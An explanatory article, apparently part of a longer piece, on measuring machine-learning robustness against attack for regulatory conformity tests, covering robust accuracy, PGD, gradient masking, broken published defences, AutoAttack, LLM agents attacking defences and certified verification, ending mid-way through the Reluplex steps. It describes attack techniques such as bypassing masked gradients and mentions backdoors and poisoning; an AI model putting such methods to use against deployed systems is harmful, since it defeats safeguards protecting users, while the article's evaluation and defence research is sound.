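# Can the robustness of machine learning models against cyberattacks be measured?

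## What a measurement of robustness would have to deliver

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. It began with work on spam filters. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could get past a learned filter by adding words typical of legitimate email. About ten years later, researchers discovered that neural networks misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. In this field, a model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving correct answers while someone is trying to make it fail.

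Regulators now want to test AI systems for robustness against attacks. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires an "appropriate" level of it from high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices and credit decisions. The Act calls resistance to deliberate attacks "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors and faults (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). A test with a pass mark needs a numerical score. Can anyone give a model such a score, and would a second laboratory get the same one?

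### A trained model as a target

Attackers often get into ordinary software through a mistake in particular lines of code, which a programmer can find and correct. A trained model has no such lines because nobody writes down the rule it follows. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the new routes of attack to this statistical, data-based character. It warns that an organisation may be unable to audit a model's weights for planted flaws as it can audit open-source code. It adds that cryptography often relies on algorithms proven secure under stated conditions, whereas the learning algorithms in wide use have no such proof, so most defences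 are justified by the observation that they seem to work.

Nolte and colleagues suggest a handy way to tell whether a weakness belongs to machine learning at all: imagine hand-written rules in place of the model, and see whether the weakness goes away. A stolen administrator password works just as well after the swap. The main attacks on models do not survive it:

- An adversarial example (the attack is also called evasion) is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a finished model gets it wrong, such as a stop sign that a car's camera reads as a speed limit sign.
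- Poisoning corrupts the data or components from which developers train a model.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a secret trigger is present.
- Theft leaves the model's answers alone: the attacker sends it queries and works out from the replies how to copy the model, or what its training data contained.

Researchers have gone furthest in measuring resistance to adversarial examples, and the field's basic definitions come from there.

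### Threat model, perturbation budget, robust accuracy

No model resists every attacker, since someone who can rewrite its weights can make it answer anything. A claim of robustness therefore starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also argue, in the guide to testing defences *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that a scientific claim must be refutable by experiment, and that without a threat model it is unclear whether any attack, or every successful one, would refute a claim of robustness.

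An attacker may want the model to make any mistake or one particular mistake. The writer of a malicious program, for example, needs a detector to pass it as harmless and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and its weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume white-box access. Cryptographers have worked on the same principle since the nineteenth century. They expect the design to leak, so they rely on keeping secret only something easy to replace, such as a key.

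Ability is the hardest of these to specify. For images, the convention is to set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that a test allows the attacker, in a stated measure of distance. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary digital images.

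The budget stands in for the judgement that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after such a small change. Real attackers don't have to stay within it. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a minimum. They argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks, though withstanding tiny changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand realistic attacks.

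With a budget in place, robust accuracy has an exact definition:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct answer, x′ an altered version of x, D the measure of distance and f(x′) the model's answer to the altered version. The term 1{f(x′) = y} is one when that answer is correct and zero when it is wrong. The minimum is taken over every alteration within the budget ε, so one alteration that causes a wrong answer makes the input's score zero. 𝔼 averages the scores over the inputs the model is likely to receive. Robust accuracy is thus the expected share of inputs for which the model is correct on every permitted alteration. When ε is zero, it equals ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs, also called clean accuracy.

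Robustness is also measured in ways other than robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also give the average size of the smallest alteration that causes an error. Nolte and colleagues describe a common practice of comparing accuracy before and after the attack and calling a model more robust the smaller the drop. The choice of measure affects how models compare. A model that falls from 90% to 35% accuracy loses 55 points and one that falls from 50% to 35% loses 15, but both have a robust accuracy of 35%.

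A firm that runs a deployed service may care more about the resources an attacker needs. Researchers had no agreed way to measure these, according to *Security of Machine Learning*, a report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues on a 2022 seminar. The participants who discussed the question thought the number of queries an attacker needs would be a suitable measure in most settings.

The minimum in the formula is hard to estimate. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws are enough to estimate an average, but they reveal almost nothing about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker, however, searches for failures deliberately. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody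 has thought of yet.

### Why a conformity test needs a measurement

A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Vagueness* that, under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must undergo one to obtain the CE marking that many products carry on the European market.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal, and a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Technical standards can set performance levels and test methods, so a pass mark for resistance to attack would naturally go into one.

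A conformity test of this kind depends on measurement because it compares a value with a threshold. It needs a defined quantity, or two laboratories may be measuring different things. It also needs a procedure that others can repeat, a known error (some idea of how far the reported value may lie from the true one), and the threshold itself. If any of these is missing, the verdict starts to depend on who ran the test.

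In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) arrive at much the same list from a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. A robustness test has to specify the system or component, the behaviour expected of it, the disturbance, the procedure and the acceptance criterion. Their list omits the size of the error, which is awkward to establish when testing with attacks. A kitchen scale may read slightly high or low, but a test by attack can only overestimate robustness, because it may miss attacks that would succeed.

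### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack finds an alteration, within the budget, that makes the model misread an image, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can check the result by feeding the altered image to the model. If the attack finds nothing, the tester cannot tell whether no harmful alteration exists or the attack was too weak to find one. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

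*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that testers accept this because checking every alteration within a pixel budget is, in general, computationally intractable. A stronger attack causes more errors and lowers the bound towards the true value. CleverHans' blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) explains that testing gives a lower bound on how often a system fails, whereas a security guarantee requires an upper bound.

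A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for one input, that no permitted alteration changes the model's right answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. Verifiers sometimes fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe, so the share of inputs with a certificate, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on the share that are safe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and the accuracy left after a standard attack, and the true value lies between them.

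In a hypothetical example of how this affects a pass mark, a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. One laboratory then tests the model with attack A, another with the stronger attack B, and a third with a verifier.

| Evidence | Images left, of 1,000 | Bearing on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | clean accuracy is 90% |
| Attack A breaks 300 | 600 | at most 60% |
| Attack B breaks 550 | 350 | at most 35% |
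| Verifier proves 200 safe | 200 | at least 20% |

With a pass mark of 50%, the laboratory using attack A passes the model and the laboratory using attack B fails it, even though both use the same images and the same budget. They can settle the disagreement by checking B's 550 altered images, which the model gets wrong. The first laboratory followed its procedure correctly but had the weaker attack, and it could not have learned this from its own results.

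If the pass mark is 30%, the model needs 300 safe images. The verifier has proved 200 safe, and another 150 have survived attack B but have not been proved safe. The model passes if at least 100 of those 150 are safe and fails otherwise, but these tools cannot determine which. For these images, only a pass mark at or below 20% or above 35% gives a verdict that no later attack or proof could overturn.

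The attack success rate is the share of attempts or targets on which an attacker reaches a stated goal. It presents the same results from the attacker's side. Of the 900 images worth attacking, A succeeds on 33% and B on 61%. This rate has the same flaw, because it describes the model and the attack together.

The measurement also has sampling error, because the 1,000 images are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. For a result of 35%, this error is about three percentage points either way. A larger sample would reduce it, but not the 15-point gap between attack B and the verifier, which is a different kind of error.

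Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), two attacks on the same handwritten-digit classifier gave upper bounds more than 22 points apart. The gap can also close completely. For one small model in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), exact verification made the two bounds meet, so the model's robust accuracy on the test images is known.

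### Which premise the doubters attack

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that robustness is a single quantity. They argue that it depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. Robustness could still be defined separately for each use. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An image classifier either names the right object or does not, but "harmful" text has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. They also report the counterargument that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, but they recommend starting with narrow, well-defined problems.

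Researchers have also questioned whether the field has a repeatable procedure. Vassilev and colleagues find that results routinely cannot be compared because papers rest on different assumptions and methods. Rando and colleagues add that companies update many leading models without notice, so a second laboratory may be testing a different model under the same name. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, was an attempt to make results comparable by testing every model against the same set of attacks.

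A fixed set of attacks makes a robustness measurement repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Carlini and colleagues hold that a test means little without adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to defeat. Designing them takes skill and invention, which are hard to write into a procedure. The seminar report by Biggio and colleagues describes the usual result of testing without them, a false sense of robustness that arises when attacks fail because of flaws in the attacks themselves.

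A measurement would also need a threshold for sufficient robustness. The AI Act gives no figure, as Tamponi and colleagues complain, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends so much on the use. The threshold cannot be 100%. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as accepting that complex models cannot resist every attack and that some risk will remain.

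*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes that each provider declare a threshold and justify it. The pass mark is then either the minimum for the field of use or the provider's claimed level minus a stated tolerance, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 50%, a claim of 60% and a tolerance of five points, the model has to score 55%. Setting the threshold still requires judgement, but auditors can examine that judgement. The proposal also doesn't address weak attacks, because a provider who had only ever run attack A would claim 60% in good faith.

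Defences that make models more robust come at a high cost, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that an organisation can manage the risk of attack without a robust model. For instance, an operator might limit the actions a fooled model can trigger. An assessor could then examine those limits without measuring the model's robust accuracy. Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying IT products, is a partial precedent from conventional security, since it has long issued certificates without quantifying a product's security.

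## Image classifiers: scores from attacks that later attacks overturned

Image classifiers have the longest record of published robustness scores. Most of the scores come from three public collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The usual attack budgets are also public, and many developers publish their models, so other researchers can re-test the scores. Between 2016 and 2020, most of the scores that several teams re-tested fell sharply.

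### How a gradient attack searches

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 brightness values. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each value up to eight steps either way, which allows as many as 10^3,780 different pictures. Nobody can try them all, so an attacker needs a way to choose which ones to try.

The loss provides one. It is a number that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. An attacker with white-box access can also compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient towards higher loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as:

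$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the picture after t steps, y its correct class, L the loss, ∇ₓL the gradient, α the step size and Π_ε the operation that keeps the picture within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting picture within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient at that picture.
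3. Move every pixel by α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original brightness, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, from ten times in a hasty test to 10,000 times in a thorough one, then start again from another random picture.

Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 on the 256-level scale, with a budget of eight and a step size of two. If the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, the pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there. A careful tester counts the picture as broken if any step of any run produces a wrong answer.

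The gradient only gives the slope of the loss at the current picture, so PGD can stop at a small peak when a much higher one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The final losses were all close together, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated pictures with a far higher loss could still exist.

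Pintor (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*, lists other reasons a search can fail: bugs in the attack's code, runs that stop too early, and gradients that are zero or misleading. Each of these produces a high score whether or not the model is robust.

Developers also use PGD for defence. In adversarial training, they run the attack on the training pictures and teach the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues reported that their models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, and they invited others to attack both.

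### Defensive distillation

An earlier defence had much better scores. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels, such as "7". The second learns from the first network's probabilities, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. During training, the developer divides the network's raw scores z by a constant T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

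$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

After training, the developer sets T back to 1. Papernot and colleagues found that the defense cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner overturned this result in less than a year. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they slightly modified a standard attack and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they published three new attacks, each for a different measure of distance. All three had a 100% success rate against distilled networks.

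Carlini and Wagner also worked out why the older attacks had failed. Because training divides the raw scores by T, the network learns to make them about T times larger. With T at 100, the scores' average total size was 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. A class that trails the leader by 5 points in an ordinary network is about 0.7% as probable as the leader. If the scores are 100 times larger, it trails by 500 points and the ratio falls to about 10^−217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by T again before computing the gradient makes one of the failed attacks work.

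The temperature results made a wrong measurement look convincing. In the original tests on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 100 steadily lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, as one would expect if distillation caused robustness. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this decline with the old attack. With their own attack, temperature had no effect on how large a change the attack needed (the correlation was −0.05). The original score was repeatable, but it measured only how well distillation blocked one attack. Another older attack kept failing after the repair, and Carlini and Wagner did not know why.

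### Gradient masking and the nine defences of 2018

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined how common this was. They attacked all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. For each defence, they used the threat model its developers had stated.

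Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. They had to find a way around each source of masking:

- Some defences process the picture with an operation that has no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's answer but, when computing the gradient, replaces the operation with a smooth approximation. For many defences it is enough to pretend that the operation leaves the picture unchanged.
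- Some defences add randomness, for example by resizing the picture by a random amount, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- Some defences pass the picture through a long loop of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker approximates the loop or rewrites the problem to avoid it.

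The developers of the random-resizing defence considered an attack that averaged over many more random draws, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack, and it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Both defences that survived used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the method of Mądry and colleagues, almost the same as the 46% in the original paper. Two teams can therefore agree on a score when the gradients are informative and both run a strong attack.

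A weak test can also rank models in the wrong order. One of the seven broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80%, far above that of adversarial training alone. Under the stronger attack, its accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

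- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

All five describe results that should be impossible if the attack works properly. The unlimited-budget check is the easiest to verify by hand. With a budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model must then give every picture the same answer, so with ten classes of equal size it can be right at most 10% of the time. One defence, based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget, and its developers presented the graph showing this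 as evidence that they had avoided masking.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice for defences that add random noise, and conclude that the signs cannot form the basis of a conclusive test.

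### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Developers responded to these results by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they had chosen from leading conferences, even though most of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

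| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after a stronger attack | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
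| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is meaningless. The developers tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made for a different copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues later used 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture at each step, or two million gradients per picture.

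Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to each picture and checks how much the model's scores change, assuming that the scores are less stable for altered pictures than for normal ones. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until the model's scores for the two matched, which reduced detection to 17%. When they also accounted for the random noise, detection fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector flagged normal pictures.

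In a third case, Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered pictures of digits to a randomised classifier, which misread them 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit a picture until the classifier got it wrong. The robust accuracy of a randomised model therefore depends on how many tries the test allows, and a test procedure would have to set that number in advance.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences, and all but one team replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. None of the attacks needed a new technique, so the original testers could have found them with published tools. The testers missed the attacks because of how they used those tools, for example by reusing an adaptive attack designed for a different defence.

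These studies do not show what share of all published defences would fail, since Athalye and colleagues covered a single conference and Tramèr and colleagues selected cases to illustrate different ideas. Nor do Tramèr and colleagues claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. But all these defences had passed peer review, and their developers had reported robustness figures that were far too high. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

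### CLEVER, a score without attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid the problem by measuring robustness without attacking the model. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how large a change to each picture must be before it can alter the model's answer.

Suppose that a model classifies a picture as a cat and that the cat score leads the dog score by six points. If the lead can shrink by at most three points per unit of distance, no change smaller than two units can turn the answer into dog. The general rule takes the smallest such distance over all rival classes:

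$$\text{safe radius}=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

Here x₀ is the picture, c is the class the model chooses, f_c and f_j are the raw scores for that class and a rival class j, and L_j is the fastest rate at which c's lead over j can change anywhere near the picture. If the values of L_j are the true ones, the rule is guaranteed to hold within that neighbourhood.

L_j is hard to find because it is a maximum over every possible picture nearby. To estimate it, CLEVER draws batches of random pictures near the original, computes the size of the gradient at each picture and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution comes from extreme value theory, the statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood from a record of yearly peaks. The distribution has a finite upper end, which CLEVER uses as its estimate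 of L_j.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking makes CLEVER unreliable, just as it makes attacks unreliable. If a model's score is flat almost everywhere and drops suddenly at a few points, random samples mostly land on the flat parts, so CLEVER underestimates L_j and reports a radius that is too large.

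Weng and colleagues cited as evidence for CLEVER that networks with defensive distillation scored better than ordinary ones, but Carlini and Wagner had broken distillation two years earlier. The two findings are partly compatible, because one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed larger changes on distilled networks, averaging 0.60 units on CIFAR-10 against 0.33 for ordinary networks. But that attack still succeeded on every picture, and Carlini and Wagner judged that distillation added almost no value.

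Later in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues addressed masking in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They added a version of the score that also uses the curvature of the model's output. They also used the smooth approximation of Athalye and colleagues for defences that process the picture with an operation that has no usable slope, and demonstrated it on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The approximation helps when the tester knows which part of the model masks the gradient and can choose a suitable replacement. Finding that part and replacing it is much the same work as designing an adaptive attack, and the resulting score is still an estimate.

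Researchers continue to propose scores of this kind. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing with an accompanying software tool, discusses one that measures how well a network separates the classes internally. Computing it is about 30 times faster than running PGD, and its rankings of CIFAR-10 models largely agree with rankings from attacks. Its developers validated it only on one family of image networks. Such a score is useful for quick screening, but because the evidence for it is its agreement with attacks, it cannot be used to find where the attacks are wrong.

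### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020, Croce and Hein instead standardised the attack. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

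Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. The RobustBench benchmark then adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and ranks models by the result.

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested 30 models, taken from RobustBench and developers' own releases, on 1,000 pictures each. When AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the usual limit, the best of the 20 CIFAR-10 models classified 67.8% of the pictures correctly. With half that limit, the best of the ten ImageNet models classified 53.9% correctly. The top three CIFAR-10 models were within 1.3 points of each other, less than the sampling error of about three points, so a different set of pictures could easily reorder them.

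Scionis and colleagues also built their own set of attacks and compared it with AutoAttack. On 13 models not used to design the set, the accuracies measured by the two methods differed by an average of 0.2 points under the per-pixel budget. Under a budget on Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), their attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. One ImageNet model's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their attacks. Under the per-pixel budget, two laboratories would usually reach the same conclusion about these models whichever method each used. Most of the models use adversarial training, which rarely hides a model's gradients.

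### Does a fixed test stay valid?

A developer who knows the four attacks can design a defence that stops those four. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the held-out data on which researchers test an ordinary model. A published set of attacks isn't held out, because developers can run it as often as they like while they adjust the defence. Even developers with no intention to cheat may fit the defence to those attacks by keeping whichever version scores best.

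*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that builds an attack for each defence from reusable parts of earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, which is a fixed test. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong. AutoAttack therefore badly overestimated the robustness of some defences, and it is impossible to tell which from its scores alone.

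Talluri describes later failures of the same kind. One popular defence adds noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack. Its high scores fell sharply in 2025, when researchers computed the gradients correctly and tested enough random draws. Researchers have also found gradient masking in a well-established form of adversarial training under certain training settings.

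Computing power is another limit. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used at most about 7,600 passes through the network per picture, while breaking k-Winners-Take-All took two million gradients. A standard could not require that much computation for every model. Yet Athalye and colleagues argue that it is not meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power to a few thousand steps, because slowing attacks down does not make a defence more robust.

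A fixed test is still useful for rejecting models, and Scionis and colleagues show that rejection can take little computation. Extra computation by the attacker can only lower a model's score, so if a new model already does worse than an established one after a third of the planned effort, the tester can stop. Accepting a model that passes requires more evidence. Years of re-testing provide some of that evidence for a model trained by a familiar method, but someone has to attempt an adaptive attack on a new kind of defence.

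### Can AI agents do the attacking?

If software could design adaptive attacks, testing would no longer depend on finding the right expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether agents based on large language models can break published defences unaided. Their benchmark includes defences written as homework-style exercises and others taken from real research code.

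One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. An agent with a stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%). A good result on simplified tasks is therefore weak evidence of an agent's value as a tester.

These scores date from March 2025. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what current agents can do. They already weaken the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Even with automated attacks, two laboratories would need the same agent and the same computing budget to repeat each other's results, and a model that passed one year might fail the next because the agent had improved.

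### Curves instead of a single budget

So far the scores have referred to one budget at a time. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. To draw one, the tester finds, for each picture i, the size d_i of the smallest change that makes the model misread it:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{d_i>\varepsilon\}$$

The curve ρ(ε) is the share of the N pictures for which the smallest harmful change is larger than the budget ε. Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the budget. Suppose that, for five pictures, the smallest harmful changes are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness steps for model A, and 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 for model B. With a budget of four steps, ρ is 60% for A and 100% for B. With a budget of eight, it is 40% for A and 0% for B.

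Scionis and colleagues found such reversals in real models. When they re-ran AutoAttack with a range of Euclidean-distance budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under the per-pixel measure, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. However, only one pair of models changed order beyond the standard budget under that measure.

The score depends even more on how distance is measured. The two CIFAR-10 models that kept 67.8% accuracy under the per-pixel budget kept only about 10% and 11% under a commonly used budget for the sum of all changes. Certifying either model as "68% robust" without naming the measure would be seriously misleading.

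Scionis and colleagues propose a single number that doesn't depend on choosing one budget. They combine the best result for each picture across all the models into an ideal curve, then score each model by the area under its own curve as a share of the area under the ideal one. This works for ranking but would make a poor pass mark, because a model's score could fall when somebody adds a better model to the comparison. They also acknowledge that their attacks all rely on gradients, so the method cannot fairly assess a defence that masks gradients. A regulator could instead use each model's curve to set a minimum accuracy at several budgets.

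In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) looked for extra information in the path that an attack takes, recording every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified pictures of clothing per model. Models with clearly different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves, and their gradients changed direction in similar ways. The number of steps before the first error separated the models better. Durgule concludes that these measurements help diagnose an attack but cannot replace robust accuracy. The experiment covers only one small network design, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

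### When the altered picture is no longer a cat

Robust accuracy assumes that the correct answer stays the same within the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by showing attacked pictures to people, and found that some of the pictures no longer showed their original class.

If an attack changes a blurry image of a cat so that people see a dog, a model that answers "dog" gives the same answer as people would, but the test counts it as wrong. A perfect score would require the model to keep answering "cat". A model that classifies images as people do therefore cannot score 100%, and a pass mark close to 100% would reward the wrong behaviour.

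Tramèr and colleagues had found a more extreme case in 2020. The developers of one defence claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. This was implausible even before anyone ran an attack, because an earlier study had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues ran needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defence.

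A benchmark could use a smaller budget or remove the pictures that people no longer recognise. The usual budget has not changed so far. Scionis and colleagues still used 8/255 as the reference for CIFAR-10 in 2026.

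## Mathematical guarantees: what a certificate proves

A certificate covers every alteration within a stated limit, so it still holds when attackers improve, unlike a score from test attacks. Certificates are therefore the strongest argument that robustness can be measured. An early demonstration came from aviation.

### Exact verification of an aircraft system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a large size for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks as a possible replacement for the table. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes. Each one takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated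 encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible combination of distances, speeds and angles.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of these networks instead. Each node in them adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

A ReLU is either active, when it passes on z unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. If a verifier knows which ReLUs are active, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find out whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them:

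1. State the opposite of the property, for example that another aircraft is straight ahead and the network still advises "clear of conflict".
2. Look for numbers that satisfy all the linear equations, and let some ReLUs break their rule for the time being.
3. Repair the broken ReLUs one by one. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive.
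4. In each case, work out tighter limits on the other nodes, which often settles their states too.
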